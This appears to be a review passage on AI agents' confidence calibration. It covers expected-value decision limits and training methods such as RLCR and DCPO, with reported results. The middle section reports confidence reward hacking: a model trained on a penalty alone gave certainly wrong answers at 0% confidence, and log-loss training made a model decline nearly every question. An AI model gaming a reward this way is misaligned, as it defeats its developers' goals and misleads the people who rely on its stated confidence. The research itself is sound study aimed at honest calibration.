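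For any gain G, loss L and test cost c, an agent without a test or an engineer should go ahead only if p is above L/(G + L). If a test is available and c is low enough to make it worth using, the agent should go ahead untested only if p is above 1 − c/L. A loss of 2,000 instead of 200 raises the first limit from 67% to 95%, while a loss of 10 lowers it to 9%.

The agent that believes 90% repairs without testing, which turns an expected gain of 35 into an expected loss of 20. Its estimate makes it undervalue the test. If the repair really had a 90% chance of working, a test could save at most 0.10 × 200 = 20, less than the 25 it costs. At 60%, the agent should stop if it can't test, and the test is worth up to 60 because it lets the agent carry out the repairs that will work.

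Miscalibration changes the decision only when one of the limits lies between the stated probability and the true one. Suppose the three coding models faced the same gain and loss with no test or engineer available, and each used its average estimate from the ordinary review for every task. Each would go ahead only if its estimate was above two thirds. Gemini, at 77%, would go ahead expecting to gain 31 per task but would lose 134. GPT, at 73%, would also go ahead and would lose 95. Claude, at 61%, would correctly decline, even though its estimate was 34 points too high.

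Real checks also miss errors. Suppose the agent replaces the test with a bug search that costs the same, misses 45% of bad repairs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The 45% matches the share of failed solutions that reviewers still rated at 70% or higher after looking for bugs, and the 10% is invented. With p at 60%, the expected value is

0.6 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 200 − 25 = −7

This is worse than stopping, whereas the reliable test was worth 35. An agent that is overconfident about its checks can therefore make the same mistake as one overconfident about its work.

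Whether the agent should ask someone or look up the answer depends on why it is unsure. If the engineers' request has two possible meanings, only they can say which one they intended. If the agent doesn't know which version of the software was running, it can look that up. Lin and colleagues describe methods that choose the question whose answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. In practice, the agent has reason to seek an answer only if it could change the decision.

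The timing matters because the loss often comes from a single step that the agent can't undo. In the repair, that step might be sending customers to the restored site. The agent can carry out the earlier steps on a copy at little risk, then reconsider before that one. If a check confirms that the first six steps worked, and the other four are independent and each 95% reliable, the chance of success has risen from 60% to 81%. If the agent consults an engineer before the switch, the engineer can still prevent the loss instead of only helping to limit it.

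## Training and instructing agents to state probabilities better

The agent in the repair example lost money because it stated a 90% chance of success when the real chance was 60%. Developers can try to prevent such errors by retraining the model, changing its instructions or correcting the probabilities it states afterwards.

### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't teach doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know".

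This score doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a model gets the same result whether it writes 60% or 95%. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained this way stated between 90% and 100% for almost every answer. On HotpotQA, the multi-step factual questions it had trained on, its calibration error still fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence. On six other question sets, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

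### Subtracting the squared error

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the score is

reward = c − (q − c)^2

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)^2 − (1 − p)q^2 = p^2 − (p − q)^2

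As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. With a chance of 0.6, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.840 | −0.360 | 0.360 |
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.238 |

An honest model's expected score is p^2, where p is the probability that its answer is right, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Using only the Brier penalty would remove this incentive, because a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, it learned to do this, and both its Brier score and its accuracy were 0.00.

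In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. RLCR's reward doesn't allow it, but would if the squared-error penalty were doubled. An answer with probability p of being correct, and honestly stated confidence p, would then earn 2p^2 − p on average. That is negative when p is between 0% and 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn zero.

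Replacing the squared error with log loss opens the same loophole for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues compared the two on a guessing game in which the model could decline to answer. The model trained with log loss declined nearly every time, while the one trained with squared error answered and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version didn't collapse and was only slightly less accurate than RLCR. However, Tan and colleagues found selective hacking on practical datasets, so a developer can't assume that a model won't find the loophole.

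Their theory also allows rewards that penalize overstatement more than understatement. Under one such reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.077 by stating 80% and 0.038 by stating 40%. In their experiments, these rewards tended to make models less confident than other rewards did. That might suit an agent that makes irreversible repairs, but a reader who takes its numbers literally will be too cautious.

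### What RLCR achieved

These are the main results for models trained on HotpotQA. The classifier in the second row is a separate language model of the same size, trained to read a finished solution and estimate whether it is right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
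| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. The RLCR model's stated probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, while the ordinary model's did not.

The gains carried over only partly to new subjects. There, the trained model's stated probabilities were off by 21 points on average, compared with 46 for the ordinary model. An error of 21 points still makes them a poor basis for a decision like the repair. After training on maths problems, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects. It also still gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, mostly on unfamiliar questions.

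The effect of RLCR also depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. Both models are far smaller than the ones behind today's leading agents, and these experiments don't show how the method works at that scale.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. *BEARING* (2026) used a reward of the same form, correctness minus a calibration penalty, to train a model that works out who is speaking to whom in a conversation. The trained model stated 100% confidence in every answer, while the untrained model had done so for only 0.5% of answers. One possible reason is that the model learns from comparisons between several attempts at the same question, so once every attempt states 100%, there is none with lower confidence to reward.

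### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a combined reward makes the goals of answering correctly and stating confidence accurately interfere with each other. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident attempts are right more often. A training step that makes the right attempts more likely also raises the model's average confidence, and a step that lowers its confidence makes those attempts less likely. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, because the proof concerns where the reward is highest, while the interference concerns the direction of the training steps on the way there.

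Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends on whether the answer is correct, and only the confidence reward affects the confidence tokens. The target confidence is the average of the attempt's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of eight attempts at the same problem that were right. If five of the eight are right, the target is 0.81 for each right attempt and 0.31 for each wrong one.

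These are the averages over five sets of maths problems, again for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, asked only for an answer | 60.4% | – |
| Correctness reward, also asked for a confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is its accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to the conflict between the goals, but having to state a confidence may also be a cause. In the second row, the ordinary model lost three points when it had to state one, and RLCR scored only 0.9 points below that. Some of the test sets are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there between RLCR's 32.8% and DCPO's 41.6% amounts to two or three problems, though each model tried them four times. DCPO was also more accurate on the larger Qwen3-14B, averaging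 64.5% to RLCR's 59.8%.

Separating correctness from confidence may also work only if the model learns both at the same time. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained only its confidence, its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that accuracy and calibration help each other during training, which is nearly the opposite of Ma and colleagues' view. Both results are consistent with confidence training coming too late once a model has settled into stating 100%.

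DCPO penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the target rather than the squared distance, and Tan and colleagues note that this isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose that five of eight attempts are right but the model can't tell which. Stating the honest 62.5% leaves an average gap of 0.234 from the targets, while stating 81% leaves 0.188, so the model is penalised less for overstating its confidence. The measured calibration was still good, but Sarfati and colleagues improved on the stated confidence of a maths model trained with a reproduction of DCPO by using a probe on its activations.

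### A cheaper kind of fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. Damani and colleagues generated 640,000 responses, 32 to each of 20,000 questions, to train one small model. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, instead sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated the share that were right and trained the model to state that share after its answer. They left the reasoning and the answer out of the training target. Their method requires the correct answers to the training questions, which fine-tuning for faithful expression does not.

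The calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on the school maths problems used for training, from 0.47 to 0.18 on harder maths, and from 0.23 to 0.06 on science questions. The model also checked its work more when its confidence was low, and its accuracy on the harder maths rose from 41% to 57%.

In a control experiment, Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random. Calibration error on the school maths problems was only about 0.05 higher than with the right labels, so around two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the model learning which questions it would get right. A model that always states 100% can reduce its calibration error a good deal just by stating lower numbers.

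### Long tasks and words

RLCR and DCPO score one confidence for one answer, but an agent on a long task needs to estimate whether the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes using a proper scoring rule to score the confidence an agent states at every step against the final outcome. Training already runs each task several times, so the success labels require no extra runs. However, a run of 50 steps produces 50 confidence statements and only one outcome, so the 50 scores are far from independent evidence.

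*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies calibration training to agents that use search. These agents were severely overconfident because the information they retrieved was often noisy. A model can learn from ordinary questions how often its own reasoning fails, but not how often search results are wrong.

Training a model to state numerical probabilities also may not change how it expresses confidence in words. A model that has learned to write "0.60" in a confidence field may still tell the engineers that it "found the cause". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge in words, and on one set of factual questions the hedges were a better confidence signal than stated percentages. As the paper acknowledges, the training used only an average interpretation of each hedge, which hides differences between readers.

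Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answer so that the hedges match a calibrated confidence. They treat a hedge as a range of probabilities that different readers might infer. In the best cases among several models and datasets, the rewriting improved faithfulness by 66% and calibration by 58% on familiar kinds of question.

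### Training against a listener

A developer who scores what a reader does with the text doesn't need to fix the meaning of each phrase. RLCR already does a simple version of this implicitly. Tan and colleagues connect rewards like RLCR's to a quiz in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Declining is better when the chance of being right is below t. One can think of t as a reader's threshold for acting, which depends on what the reader stands to gain and lose.

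Suppose many readers see the same stated confidence q, and each acts if q is above their own threshold t. If the share of readers near each threshold is proportional to 1 − t, their average payoff is 1 − (1 − q)^2 when the answer is right and −q^2 when it is wrong. These payoffs equal RLCR's reward, so RLCR trains a model to be useful to readers who take its stated confidence literally and face different stakes.

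*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model to write passages that a second model, acting as the reader, uses to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The writer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

Suppose the outage agent's evidence supports 70% for the settings change, 25% for the software update and 5% for anything else. If the reader comes away from the agent's note with these probabilities, the expected reward is −0.75. If the agent instead writes, without hedging, that the settings change was the cause, and the reader concludes 97%, 2% and 1%, the expected reward is −1.23. The reward therefore favors hedging here without requiring anyone to define "probably".

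LACIE, another method from 2024, rewards a speaker according to how confident it sounds to a listener. Tan and colleagues say this encourages the speaker to abstain when unsure.

The drawback is that the model learns to suit the reader it trained with. Models tend to read "possible" as a higher probability than people do, so an agent trained with a model as its listener could learn to use the word for events whose probability people would then underestimate. A listener's own opinion may also affect how it interprets what it reads, as happened with the older models in the study of headlines. Developers would need to repeat the test with people and with other models before trusting the result.

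### What developers ask for in writing

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. Anthropic also asks that the memories Claude writes for itself be clear, and that any approvals they mention be easy to verify. An outage note that read "rollback approved" would fail that test unless it named who had approved it. A clear note can still omit a probability, so the need to record one has to come from the general requirement of calibration.

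The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec instead ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. RLCR's reward produces the same order if a hedge means 50% confidence and a refusal counts as a wrong answer at 0% confidence. The five outcomes then earn 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1. But the ranking alone doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and a model needs those differences to decide when a hedge is worthwhile.

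A developer has to test separately whether a model follows the document's instructions. Counting how many factual questions the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines doesn't measure calibration, because a model could decline half of the questions and be far too confident about the rest. The developer has to collect stated probabilities along with the outcomes. For notes, it also has to check whether the probability is still there when a later session reads them.

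### Choosing between training and cheaper measures

Most people who run agents can't retrain the model, so the practical choice is often between a prompt and a correction.

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for an analysis of doubts | Longer answers | Text only | Small effect, or a general drop in confidence |
| Statistical correction | A record of resolved estimates | Stated numbers and outcomes | Wrong once the model or the type of question changes |
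| Separate classifier | Training and running a second model | Answers marked right or wrong | Weaker on new subjects |
| Fine-tuning on success rates | Repeated samples and a short training run | The model's weights | May mostly lower the numbers |
| Reinforcement learning | Many thousands of scored attempts | The model's weights | Lost accuracy, or a reward the model can exploit |

Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. This lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34 and lengthened its answers from 92 to 224 tokens. The model trained with RLCR scored 0.09 when told to skip the analysis and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from training. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that methods applied while a model runs need no retraining but depend on the model's existing ability to correct itself.

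The evidence on corrections is more mixed. Damani and colleagues' classifier, which took the whole solution as input, came close to RLCR on familiar questions. Ma and colleagues' classifier, a small network given just token probabilities, lowered the error only to 0.271, compared with 0.128 for DCPO.

A statistical correction such as extremizing uses only the final number. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that a calibrator that also uses the text did better than forecasting-specific fine-tuning. They call for a comparison in which training and correction get the same data, model and amount of computation. Until someone runs it, an operator with a few hundred resolved estimates has good reason to try correction before training.

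Nearly all the methods tested for improving the notes an agent writes for itself are instructions or formats, such as Kwon's labelled fields and Nakayashiki's neutral prompt. Liu, Hao and colleagues trained a model to write better notes, but their reward didn't score stated probabilities.

The RLCR and DCPO experiments used questions that the model answered on the spot. They don't show whether a model that correctly states a probability of 70% will still write "70%" when it later summarises its work. Listener-based training could address this with little change, because a developer can treat a later session as the listener and score its conclusions. The developer would give a fresh session only the summary, ask it for the probability of each possible cause of the failure, and reward the model that wrote the summary according to how well those probabilities matched the cause engineers eventually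 found.
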